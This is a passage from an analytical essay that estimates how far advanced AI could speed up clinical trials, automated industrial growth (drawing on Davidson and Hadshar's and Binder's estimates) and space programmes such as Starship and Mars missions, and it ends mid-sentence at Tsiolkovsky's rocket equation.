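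Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients vary. If the drug raises average density by a quarter of a standard deviation, the trial needs about 250 patients per group. That makes 500 in total, which matches the low end of the Institute's estimate. A detectable increase in density is not enough, however. The abstract of *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density* describes a minimum difference that a trial must reach before its result predicts fewer fractures.

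Even with this shortcut, an osteoporosis drug would need about three years from the start of Phase III to approval, including recruitment, analysis and review. FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip density after 24 months as the measure, whereas the Institute had expected trials to take under 18 months. The same researchers also found a strong link between density at 12 months and fracture risk, so regulators might one day accept an earlier scan.

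Smaller trials also reveal fewer harms. If 250 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 80. With 500 people, the limit is about 1 in 170. A trial of either size would almost certainly have missed odanacatib's stroke risk. Regulators could ask for longer safety studies after approval, but patients would take the drug in the meantime.

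Surrogates can also be wrong. In a 1990s trial, fluoride raised bone density but didn't prevent fractures, because it changed the chemistry of bone and made it denser but more brittle. Most newer osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that build and break down bone, and the Institute considers fluoride an exception. But an AI system that designs drugs with unfamiliar mechanisms could produce more exceptions, since a marker validated on old drugs may not predict the effects of a new kind.

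### What governments can change

Teslo distinguishes trials that validate a drug from earlier, smaller trials that mainly help scientists learn how it behaves in people. She wants governments to make these earlier trials much faster, partly because better AI models require more results from human trials.

Teslo's example is Australia, where most early trials can begin once a hospital or university ethics committee approves them. The company only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a study. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a drug before its first human trial. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. An opinion piece in Persuasion describes Australian trials as 2.5 to 3 times cheaper and faster, with no increase in harm to participants over 30 years. Neither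 figure comes from a controlled comparison, and companies may send their simpler drugs to Australia.

The FDA has made or proposed several changes since 2025. The table draws on FDA (2026) and on BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*, a trade-press account.

| Date | Change | Time it is meant to save |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Plan to phase out required animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs | – |
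| June 2025 | Vouchers for drugs that serve "national priorities" | Review in 1–2 months instead of 10–12 |
| February 2026 | One pivotal trial, instead of two, as the normal requirement | – |
| June 2026 | Clearer rules on the manufacturing data needed for Phase I | 6–12 months |
| June 2026 | Proposed pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare first-in-human trials | Part of a wider goal of 6–12 months |

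A drug that benefited fully from both a voucher and the clearer Phase I rules would save 14 to 23 months. That is 12 to 20% of the 117 months that Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply from laboratory to approval, which is useful but far less than the tenfold speed-up that Amodei forecasts for biology. Few drugs will get both. By June 2026, seven drugs had been approved with vouchers, and patient and industry groups were calling for a pause because the FDA had not explained how it chose them.

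Requiring one pivotal trial instead of two saves money more reliably than time, because companies can run two at the same time. It also weakens the evidence. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a single trial at the usual standard, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two trials. The FDA therefore still wants confirming evidence, which might come from earlier trials or laboratory work. AI could strengthen some of that evidence, for example by explaining how a drug works.

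The US health department estimates that its whole Operation TrialBlazer programme could halve the time it takes to run US trials, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*. Former regulators doubt that the FDA can do much alone. Harpreet Singh, who once ran one of its cancer divisions, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most delays in early trials arise at hospitals and clinics.

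The agency partly agrees. In August, FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) attributed delays after the agency has given permission to ethics reviews, contracts with trial sites and slow enrolment. It put the length of a Phase I trial at up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. Patients in the two countries don't differ enough to explain that gap, so much of it must come from how trials are organised.

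Amodei wants to go further than these reforms. He told Patel that the present system grew up around "drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects", and that much of it may be unnecessary once drugs are clearly safe and effective. The event formula supports his argument on effectiveness, because trials can quickly show that a strong drug works. Safety can take longer to establish. Odanacatib worked well, but nobody knew that it raised the risk of stroke until thousands of women had taken it for years.

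### What AI saves in running a trial

AI can also help with trial work such as finding patients, checking data and writing reports. In August 2026 the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, an academic group, estimated how much time and money a software agent that monitors cancer trials would save. *New Tufts CSDD Analysis Finds AI Agents Can Deliver* (2026), an announcement by Medable, which sells the agent, reports a saving of about 18 weeks and up to $21 million per drug programme. Enrolment would finish 109 to 119 days sooner, and staff would close the database about two weeks earlier.

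These savings come from a model, and no one compared trials that used the agent with trials that didn't. Medable supplied the figures for time saved and the agent's cost, and Tufts combined them with its own data on cancer trials. Tufts CSDD's *Evidence in the Literature on Investigative Site Usage and Experience* (2025) discloses that Medable also helps fund a consortium that the Tufts centre runs. Medable's chief medical officer told PharmaVoice that she expected similar gains for other diseases but had no data on them.

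Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* reported the saving as 10 weeks, and neither account explains the difference. The right figure may depend on the kind of trial. When a trial has to wait for a set number of events, faster enrolment brings the result forward by only about half the time saved, because doctors were already following the patients who joined early. On that basis, Medable's numbers would give a saving of about 10 weeks. Eighteen weeks is about 5% of the roughly seven years between a first human trial and approval, or 10% if a company saved that much in both Phase II and Phase III.

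Other companies promise more. Perrigo (2026) reports in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* that Formation Bio, which buys promising drugs and runs the trials itself, says it can save up to half of a trial's time. It uses AI for recruitment, paperwork and analysis and leaves the treatment period unchanged. Halving a trial this way would be hard. Rentosertib's Phase III trial takes three years, including one year of treatment, so Insilico would have to cut the other two years to six months. OpenAI cites a more modest estimate that AI could shorten the clinical stage by more than 20%, or about 20 months if that stage lasts 8.3 years.

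None of this has yet shown up in average trial times. Trials averaged 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013 and 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018, by OpenAI's figures, and IQVIA's more recent data show them lengthening further. Ken Getz, who directs the Tufts centre, told PharmaVoice that new tools have generally added time because companies add them to inefficient processes. He expects AI agents to be different because they take over the labour-intensive work.

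Axios lists some jobs that software can't do by itself, including finding suitable patients, getting their consent, and making and distributing the drug. Some of these could go faster with better organisation. When the biotech company Alvea was developing a DNA vaccine, the first few suppliers quoted about two years to make the main ingredient. In the interview *How to speedrun a new drug application*, the company says it normally responds to such quotes by contacting every supplier in the world, picking the best people and redesigning their process so that steps run in parallel. AI could do much of this searching and planning for every drug company at once.

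### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are a precedent for trials that take less than a year. Developers had a vaccine by the spring of 2020 and waited about nine months for approval, according to Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days*. Design had become the short part of the process, as it might with powerful AI. Trials took most of the remaining time, even though governments treated the project as an emergency.

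The event formula explains why those trials could go so fast. Suppose 30,000 people join a trial during a pandemic, half of them get a vaccine that prevents 90% of cases, and 1% of the unvaccinated fall ill each month. The trial records 165 cases a month, so in less than a month it has 150, enough for a fairly precise estimate. If only 2% of the unvaccinated fell ill each year, the same trial would need more than five months. Infections also become apparent within days, whereas a drug for a slow disease may take years to make any difference.

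Money and urgency helped too. Governments paid for production before the results were in, and regulators decided within weeks of getting the data. Few diseases will get this kind of support, and a government could not give it to hundreds of drugs at once without far more trial sites and staff.

Some people thought the vaccine trials were still too slow, since more than 10,000 people a day were dying with COVID-19 in 2020. 1DaySooner found 38,000 volunteers in 166 countries for challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated people instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* considers how much time could have been saved if challenge trials and a larger safety study had replaced Phase III. Researchers eventually ran a challenge trial, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Such trials only work for diseases that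 doctors can give to volunteers quickly and at acceptable risk, which rules out conditions that take decades to develop, such as age-related bone loss.

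## How fast automated industry could grow

More and faster trials would need more clinics, laboratories and drug plants. An economy's capacity to build depends on its machines and the people who run them, and only the machines can multiply quickly. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that factories can double their equipment within weeks or months, but that the extra equipment is useless without extra workers. If robots could do the work, factories could build more robots and more factories, which could in turn build still more.

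### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, named this process and divided it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough factors: output would double as average workers came close to the best ones, triple as average firms came close to the best-run ones, and double again as people who lost office jobs moved into manual work.

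The tenfold figure is probably the weakest in the note. Making ten times as many goods takes roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, no matter who directs the workers. Damon Binder, whose estimate appears below, calculates that electricity output would need at least five years to grow eightfold even if robots did all the work. He also expects much smaller gains from better management. In a typical industry, a plant in the top tenth makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants.

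In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. One of their two methods for reaching this figure starts with American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times faster.

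The other estimate starts from a single robot. A labourer earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would lengthen the payback time to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering would shorten it again to about one year.

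Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Across a range of industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. If costs halved after every three doublings, and the first three doublings took three years, the next three would take 18 months and the three after that would take nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years.

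The third stage involves very small machines, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar base their speed limit on animals with brains. They suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show only that fast copying is physically possible. Binder points out that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or form large rigid structures.

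Davidson and Hadshar describe their note as rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. For the robot stage, they claim only that doubling would take something like a year, not a month or a decade, and in one line of the appendix they allow for "a few years".

### What an input-output table records

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tried to replace such comparisons with data on the whole American economy. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He assumes that such AI could also control robots and that no other new technology arrives.

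Binder's data come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, of which Binder could use 398.

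The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production. A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how this works.

Suppose a machine factory needs $1 of installed machinery and 25 cents of electricity for every $1 of machines it makes in a year. A power station needs $4 of machinery for every $1 of electricity it generates in a year. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year. The economy owns $200 of machinery, and robots do all the work at no cost.

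If half the machinery is in factories, they make $100 of machines a year and use $25 of electricity. The other $100 of machinery, in the power stations, generates exactly that much. Of the new machines, $20 worth replaces those that wore out and $80 worth adds to the stock:

growth rate = (100 − 20) ÷ 200 = 40% a year

At that rate the economy doubles every 1.7 years (0.69 ÷ 0.4). It grows more slowly if the money is divided any other way between factories and power stations. With $120 in factories and $80 in power stations, the stations generate only $20 of electricity, enough to make $80 of machines, and growth falls to 30%. With $80 in factories and $120 in power stations, the economy also makes only $80 of machines, and some of the electricity is wasted. Von Neumann's method finds the best division for any number of industries, which is the one where they all grow at the same rate.

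Growth is slower under more realistic assumptions. If people consume half of the $80 surplus, growth falls to 20% a year and the doubling time rises to 3.5 years. If they instead reinvest the whole surplus, but each new machine takes six months to start working, growth falls to about 32% a year and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years.

A real economy today would gain little from adding 40% to its machinery each year, because it would soon run out of people to operate the machines. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce. The economy in the earlier example, with $2.50 of machinery for each $1 of yearly output, would grow by 35% a year instead of 3% if it reinvested everything.

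### A doubling time of about a year

Binder gives the full calculation in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He prices a robot at $30,000. If it replaces workers who cost $30 an hour and runs around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a complication to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Plants staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
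|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could work at night but machines would still need cooling and repair. His main estimates are a doubling time of about a year, well under two years with construction delays, and 20 months if half of output is reinvested. The 20-month figure seems to leave out the delays. With them included, halving the growth rate gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

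In his own series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 when plants are staffed around the clock, although he claims in his essay that even a rise this large would not slow growth significantly.

The result is not peculiar to the United States. Using coarser data for 18 countries and excluding two with unreliable figures, Binder found doubling times from 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany.

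Oil is the natural resource most likely to run short, because building about four times today's stock of buildings and machines would use up most of what remains. Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power or with solar panels and four hours of battery storage gives a doubling time of about a year and a half. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough.

Metals matter less because mining is only about 1% of output. Miners now dig ore containing about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900, and an economy ten times larger would have to use ore with about 0.15%. Binder estimates that mining each tonne of copper would then take about three times as much equipment, but this would barely slow the economy as a whole.

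### Building up from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output today to 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the change from one mix to the other, using 71 industries and holding people's consumption at today's level.

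Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because these industries start small and other industries' output can be redirected to them. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, since it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. In Binder's model, electricity output doubles in about four years and doubles again in roughly two more. Staffing plants around the clock would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four.

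The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Factories and other businesses bought only about 7,000 humanoid robots for work in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, so the total would have to double about every four months. The rapid growth in Chinese shipments of humanoids for all purposes makes this pace less implausible. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts a rise from 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months.

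The pace also depends on how much investors put in, but less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into an automated sector. If they put in 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector's own growth soon outweighs the original investment.

### If one task in twenty still needs people

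In the economic models described earlier, a few tasks that resist automation, the weak links, can hold back everything else. Binder replies that workers replaced by robots could do those tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, all workers could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so at one doubling a year the limit would arrive about four years after fast growth began. Binder expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then, which goes beyond his assumption of fixed technology. His reply also requires that people can learn the remaining work. That seems plausible for fitting cables in a new building, but less so for repairing the machines that make computer chips.

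### Short-lived machines and solar panels

Current production methods are a poor guide to what a robot economy would choose, because companies designed them around expensive workers and low interest rates. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore considers any method that exists or once existed. Factories would no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Once robots make labour cheap, factories could also return to older methods. For example, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and little machinery would be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and a great deal of machinery. Under these assumptions, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

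The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast energy supply could grow with better technology. A solar-powered economy can grow no faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them. Today's panels take about a year to do this, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder designed a system of panels, cables and storage that would last only one year, since an economy that doubles every few months would gain little from more durable equipment.

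Binder's system, with power lines 1,000 kilometres long, takes 0.9 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers on average. A watt is one joule a second, so the system delivers as much energy as it took to build in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Adding the energy needed to build the factories raises the shortest possible doubling time to 13 days, and adding the time those factories take to start work raises it to 16. Allowing for transport delays, Binder puts the limit at between about ten days and a month.

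This is a limit on speed, not a forecast. The design needs abundant robots and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes in large quantities. At about 100 terawatts, a few doublings of the world's power supply, the buildout would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, though Binder suggests substitutes. He also thinks that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are long and harder to analyse from physics.

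### Dollars in place of tonnes

The tables record dollars, but the argument is about physical quantities such as steel and electricity. Binder replies that 402 industries are enough detail for dollars to track physical quantities closely, and that Leontief used such tables in 1945 to predict America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered five years of fairly ordinary growth, while Binder applies the method to an economy in which machinery's share of output is 16 times larger and most prices have changed.

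Measurements in dollars can be misleading. In Binder's figures, Ireland appears able to double its economy in 0.6 years because multinational companies report profits there that they earned elsewhere, which makes Irish factories look extraordinarily productive. Binder sets Ireland aside, but smaller distortions of the same kind could affect any industry with high profits.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts for relying on a model in which output always rises in proportion to capital. Binder's calculation makes the same assumption, that two identical factories produce twice as much as one. This is reasonable for factories, and he adjusts for the most obvious exceptions, ore and oil.

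### Robots in 2026

Binder's most important assumption is that AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. He argues that hardware is not the obstacle, because machines under competent control can already do skilled work. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons operate with them.

Factory trials suggest that control is only part of the problem. At the Chinese car-parts maker ZhaoFeng, 15 humanoid robots load parts with a success rate above 98%, City News Service reports. Each cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker needs about 15. At that speed, a 2% failure rate means about two failures an hour. The robots couldn't hold the parts steadily at first and needed around 15,000 practice grasps. City News Service expects it to take at least eight years before robots can do harder jobs in car factories, such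 as welding, painting and fitting wiring.

At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot loaded 90,000 metal parts over 11 months, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It did only this task, in a space the company had prepared for it. Nobody has yet published evidence that a humanoid on a production line pays for itself.

Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands are now as dexterous as human hands but don't match their sense of touch. Durability is also a problem, since doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoid shipments went to entertainment, data collection or research.

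Prices are falling quickly, however. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about $23,000. That is below Binder's $30,000, though these robots can't yet do a worker's job. Better AI may also reduce the need for practice. OpenAI's Astra, which its developers did not design for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture with a robotic arm. The founder of one robotics laboratory expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

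The number of ordinary industrial robots has grown much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the increase in 2025 at 9%, a rate that doubles the number every eight years. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from about 603,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). These robots mostly repeat programmed movements, so their past growth is weak evidence of what would happen after AGI. But these figures suggest that the industry isn't planning for explosive growth this decade.

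### Permits, power grids and specialised suppliers

The delays in Binder's table cover building and delivery but not permission to build. His model of faster methods sets all regulatory time to zero. It also leaves out the waits of several years for turbines and transformers, because he attributes them to queues rather than manufacturing time.

That is fair for the long run, because manufacturers can expand until the queue clears. It is harder to defend for the first doubling, which depends on electricity, since new power plants and grid connections need that equipment. If permits and queues added three years, the first doubling of electricity would take about seven years instead of four. Regulators would then have to approve roughly twice as many projects every year. Slow construction matters less once growth is under way. If money spent on buildings sat idle for two years on average, the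 doubling time with plants staffed around the clock would rise only from 11 months to 17.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process but doubts that it could stop it. A state or country that refused the robots would see its neighbours get richer, and even if the United States and China both refused, another country would probably accept them. But a permissive country would still need equipment and chips that only a few companies know how to make.

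Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this point about the most advanced chips, which depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow deliveries by expanding the industry further. He also acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his tables could hide a shortage within a larger industry, such as a shortage of one kind of machine in figures averaged over all chipmaking.

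The amount of computing power needed is also uncertain. Binder assumes that one server can replace more than 100 workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. He accepts that growth would be considerably slower if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power, though he expects costs to fall.

Another reader asked who would buy so many goods. Binder's essay notes that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output, or only three or four doublings. After that, growth would need other customers, such as governments in an arms race.

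In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but thinks he has said very little about how likely it is. Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that very large productivity gains would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. Binder also thinks current systems are not close to AGI. His estimate is conditional on, among other things, robots that can do nearly all factory and construction work, which the trials at ZhaoFeng and BMW are still far from showing. The estimate also does not independently confirm Davidson and Hadshar's, since they credit Binder with helping to suggest the first of their two methods.

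### Factories and new medicines

An economy growing at Binder's maximum rate would mostly make machinery, metal and buildings. He notes that its growth wouldn't depend on whether AI could replace doctors, and his calculation assumes no research. The economy could therefore double several times without anyone discovering a new drug.

More factories could still help research by supplying laboratories. On the earlier estimate, abundant thinking might call for a 200-fold expansion of laboratories. That would take nearly eight years at one doubling a year, after the slower years of building up. Even AGI can't shorten some steps, and Binder's examples include the growth cycles of living things and the hardening of concrete.

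Clinical trials would gain even less. Robots could lower costs by building clinics and making trial drugs, and this might allow more trials at once, but they could not supply patients or shorten the years of follow-up that a fracture trial needs. The model fits spacecraft better, because a factory can build extra rockets to test.

Cheap production would probably help patients sooner through existing medicines than through new ones. Automated plants, clinics and delivery vehicles could bring vaccines and antibiotics to more people without new discoveries or trials.

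## Space engineering

Automated factories could build spare rockets, but these speed up a space programme only if its engineers can fly them and learn from the results. Engineers can do this every few weeks near Earth, but only about every two years on Mars. A probe sent to the nearest star could not report back for more than eight years.

### Test flights near Earth

AI could save the most time in work done on the ground, where it could try many more engine and heat shield designs in simulation, write and check the flight software, and plan the mission. After a failure, it could go through the sensor data overnight. But a simulation leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of. SpaceX learned of two problems by flying Starship, the giant rocket it is developing. On the seventh flight, a propellant leak was too large for the ship's safety systems to handle, and on the twelfth, 13 of the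 booster's 33 engines failed to restart for the return.

Starship consists of a booster and an upper stage, called the ship, and SpaceX intends to reuse both. Starship had flown 15 times, in three versions, by mid-November 2026.

| Version | Flights | Failed launches | Average gap between flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 6, from April 2023 to November 2024 | 2 | 116 days |
| Block 2 | 5, from January to October 2025 | 3 | 68 days |
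| Block 3 | 4, from May to November 2026 | 0 | 58 days |

The gaps between Starship flights have shrunk, but design changes have brought failures and delays. The first three Block 2 flights failed after four successes in a row with Block 1. Block 3 then took seven months to reach the launch pad, and SpaceX scrapped its first booster after a test damaged it. In November 2024 a SpaceX manager hoped for as many as 25 flights in 2025, but the company flew five.

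Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, on its 14th flight. On the next flight, the ship circled the Earth 14 times and the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*. The booster missed its catch and came down in the Gulf. *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (Cameron and Kovac, 2026) reports that two flights earlier the booster had exploded when it hit the water, so even a successful launch can leave a lot to fix.

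If analysis and redesign take up half of the 58 days between flights and AI cuts that half to almost nothing, SpaceX could fly about once a month, twice as often as now. Flying even more often would require faster construction, repair and ground testing.

Starship's second flight came seven months after its first. Other new rockets have taken longer. The gap was eight months for Europe's Ariane 6, nine for the American Vulcan, ten for Blue Origin's New Glenn, and eleven for Japan's H3, which failed on its first flight.

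### Licences

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has held up Starship launches at least twice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in early September 2023 that the second rocket was ready, but the FAA issued the licence only in mid-November. SpaceX said in early August 2024 that the fifth was ready, and flew it on 13 October, the day after it got permission. The FAA said SpaceX had changed the rocket and its flight plan, which required a longer review.

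Together, these waits came to about 20 weeks, or roughly a tenth of the 43 months between Starship's first flight and its 15th, so instant licences would not have changed the programme much. But if AI and robots shortened everything else, the same 20 weeks would be a much larger share of the total. AI could draft the safety and environmental studies, but the agency would still have to read them and consult other agencies and the public.

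In May 2025 the FAA raised its annual limit on Starship launches at SpaceX's Texas base from 5 to 25. SpaceX has stayed well below the new limit, but a serious Mars programme would come close to it.

### Mars windows

Earth takes 365 days to go round the Sun and Mars takes 687, so Earth overtakes Mars at regular intervals:

time between launch windows = 1 ÷ (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days, or about 26 months

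The lowest-energy trajectories to Mars are available for only a few weeks at a time, four or five times a decade. After the window in late 2026, which Starship is missing, the next ones fall around the end of 2028, early 2031, spring 2033, summer 2035 and autumn 2037. Having a rocket ready early helps little. New Glenn launched two small NASA probes towards Mars in November 2025, but the plan was for them to wait in space for a year until the next window.

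The lowest-energy trip to Mars takes about 259 days, so a craft that leaves in one launch window lands about 17 months before the next. If engineers need 24 months to fix whatever went wrong, the repaired design misses that window and flies 52 months after the first craft. If AI cuts the repair to 12 months, the new design can fly after 26 months. Cutting the repair to one month would not allow an earlier flight, because the craft would still have to wait for the window.

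Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2030 and the next landing attempt, in the 2031 window, fails. The 2033 attempt succeeds, cargo and equipment follow in 2035, and a crew leaves in 2037 and lands in 2038. Even if AI did all its thinking in an afternoon, this schedule would stay the same unless the planners accepted more risk and skipped a step. A crew using the lowest-energy trajectories also has to wait about 15 months on Mars for the planets to line up again. This makes the round trip 32 months long, so the next launch window from Earth closes before they get home.

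SpaceX can do much of the learning near Earth, however, where it can practise refuelling, long flights and life support in any month. Better engines could also shorten the trip to Mars and widen the launch windows, but they would need their own test programme.

### Sending many craft at once

A programme with plenty of rockets could send several craft in each launch window. If each has an independent 30% chance of landing safely, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But craft of the same design tend to share flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the heat shield is too weak for Mars, which would destroy all five, and that otherwise each craft has an independent 60% chance of landing safely. A single craft still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds falls to 49%.

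Sending five different designs would reduce this problem. The craft could also wait in orbit around Mars and land one at a time, so engineers could study each attempt and send new software to the rest. This would allow several rounds of testing in one window for anything that software can fix. Fixing a weak heat shield would still have to wait for the next window, as would applying any lesson that takes a year on the surface to learn, such as whether a fuel plant keeps working in the dust.

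Many craft also need a lot of propellant. A Starship bound for the Moon or Mars has to refuel in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet demonstrated and hopes to try in early 2027. Estimates for the Moon lander run from six to 22 tanker flights. If a Mars ship needed as many, a fleet of five would take 30 to 110 flights. Fitting these into the 26 months between Mars launch windows would require one launch every 26 days at the low end and one a week at the high end, compared with one every 58 days now. Robot factories would help most in raising the launch rate, along with reuse of the rockets.

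### When forecasters expect people on Mars

Public forecasts of a crewed Mars landing are not conditional on AGI, although Metaculus has the tools for such a question. In October 2025, 379 Metaculus forecasters put the first human landing in January 2044, according to the figures beside Kostas's *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (2022). The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2036 to May 2057. About a year earlier, the median beside isinlor's *How big will be the first crew sent to Mars?* had been December 2042, so the expected landing had moved back about as fast as time passed.

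The January 2044 date is about 13 years after the platform's median for the first general AI system, enough time for six launch windows. If forecasters thought AGI would quickly bring people to Mars, the two dates should be closer together. They may doubt that anyone will pay for the trip. In April 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 69% chance that AGI would come before a person walked on Mars, according to *Will we get AGI before 2026?*.

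Forecasts about SpaceX are more optimistic and less consistent. In November 2025, the Metaculus page for Greg's *Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?* (2016) showed a 0.1% chance, but 19 forecasters there gave SpaceX a 40% chance of landing a person before 2035. That contradicts the larger group's forecast of a 25% chance that anyone lands before November 2036. The same 19 forecasters gave a 20% chance that SpaceX would also bring someone home before 2035. Another Metaculus page, by traviswfisher (2018), showed 35% for the same outcome, with 22 forecasters. On ordinary trajectories, a crew has to leave by early 2031 to be home before 2035, so 35% looks far too high.

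An uncrewed landing is much more likely. In late 2025, Metaculus gave SpaceX a 17% chance of landing anything on Mars before 2030, and by June 2026 traders on Solflare's *Will SpaceX land anything successfully on Mars before 2030?* put it at 32%. The odds on *When will Starship land on Mars?*, another Manifold market, reflect the launch windows. Its 13 traders gave 8% to 2027, 26% to 2029 and 18% to 2031, but no more than 4% each to 2028 and 2030.

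### Exploratory engineering

Some forecasts go far beyond Mars. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, argues that a huge population of superhuman AI agents would, after a year or two, "likely develop truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), a newsletter essay in which JS Denain and Anson Ho give their own views, questions this claim. They think it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. They are less sure that enough clever workers could then build anything within a couple of years, because hardly anyone has worked out how hard the particular technologies would be to build.

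One proposed method starts with a single technology and defines it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. The researcher then sets assumptions about the AI, such as the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control, and estimates how long the work would take. For a crewed Mars landing, much of the estimate would come from counting launch windows.

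This extends an older method called exploratory engineering, in which engineers design things to learn what future factories could make, rather than to build them, as LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* explains. Critics dismiss the method as "armchair speculation" because nobody can test the designs by experiment, according to doc.surf's *Exploratory engineering*.

One of the three objections to their proposal that Denain and Ho answer is that others have already done this work. They reply that most existing work measures something else. They too find GDP a poor guide to particular technologies and fruit flies weak evidence about machines. They add that earlier exploratory engineering rarely included explicit assumptions about AI, and that the only public example they know of that includes them is Binder's solar power system.

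Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful. Denain and Ho cite two successes. In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation is:

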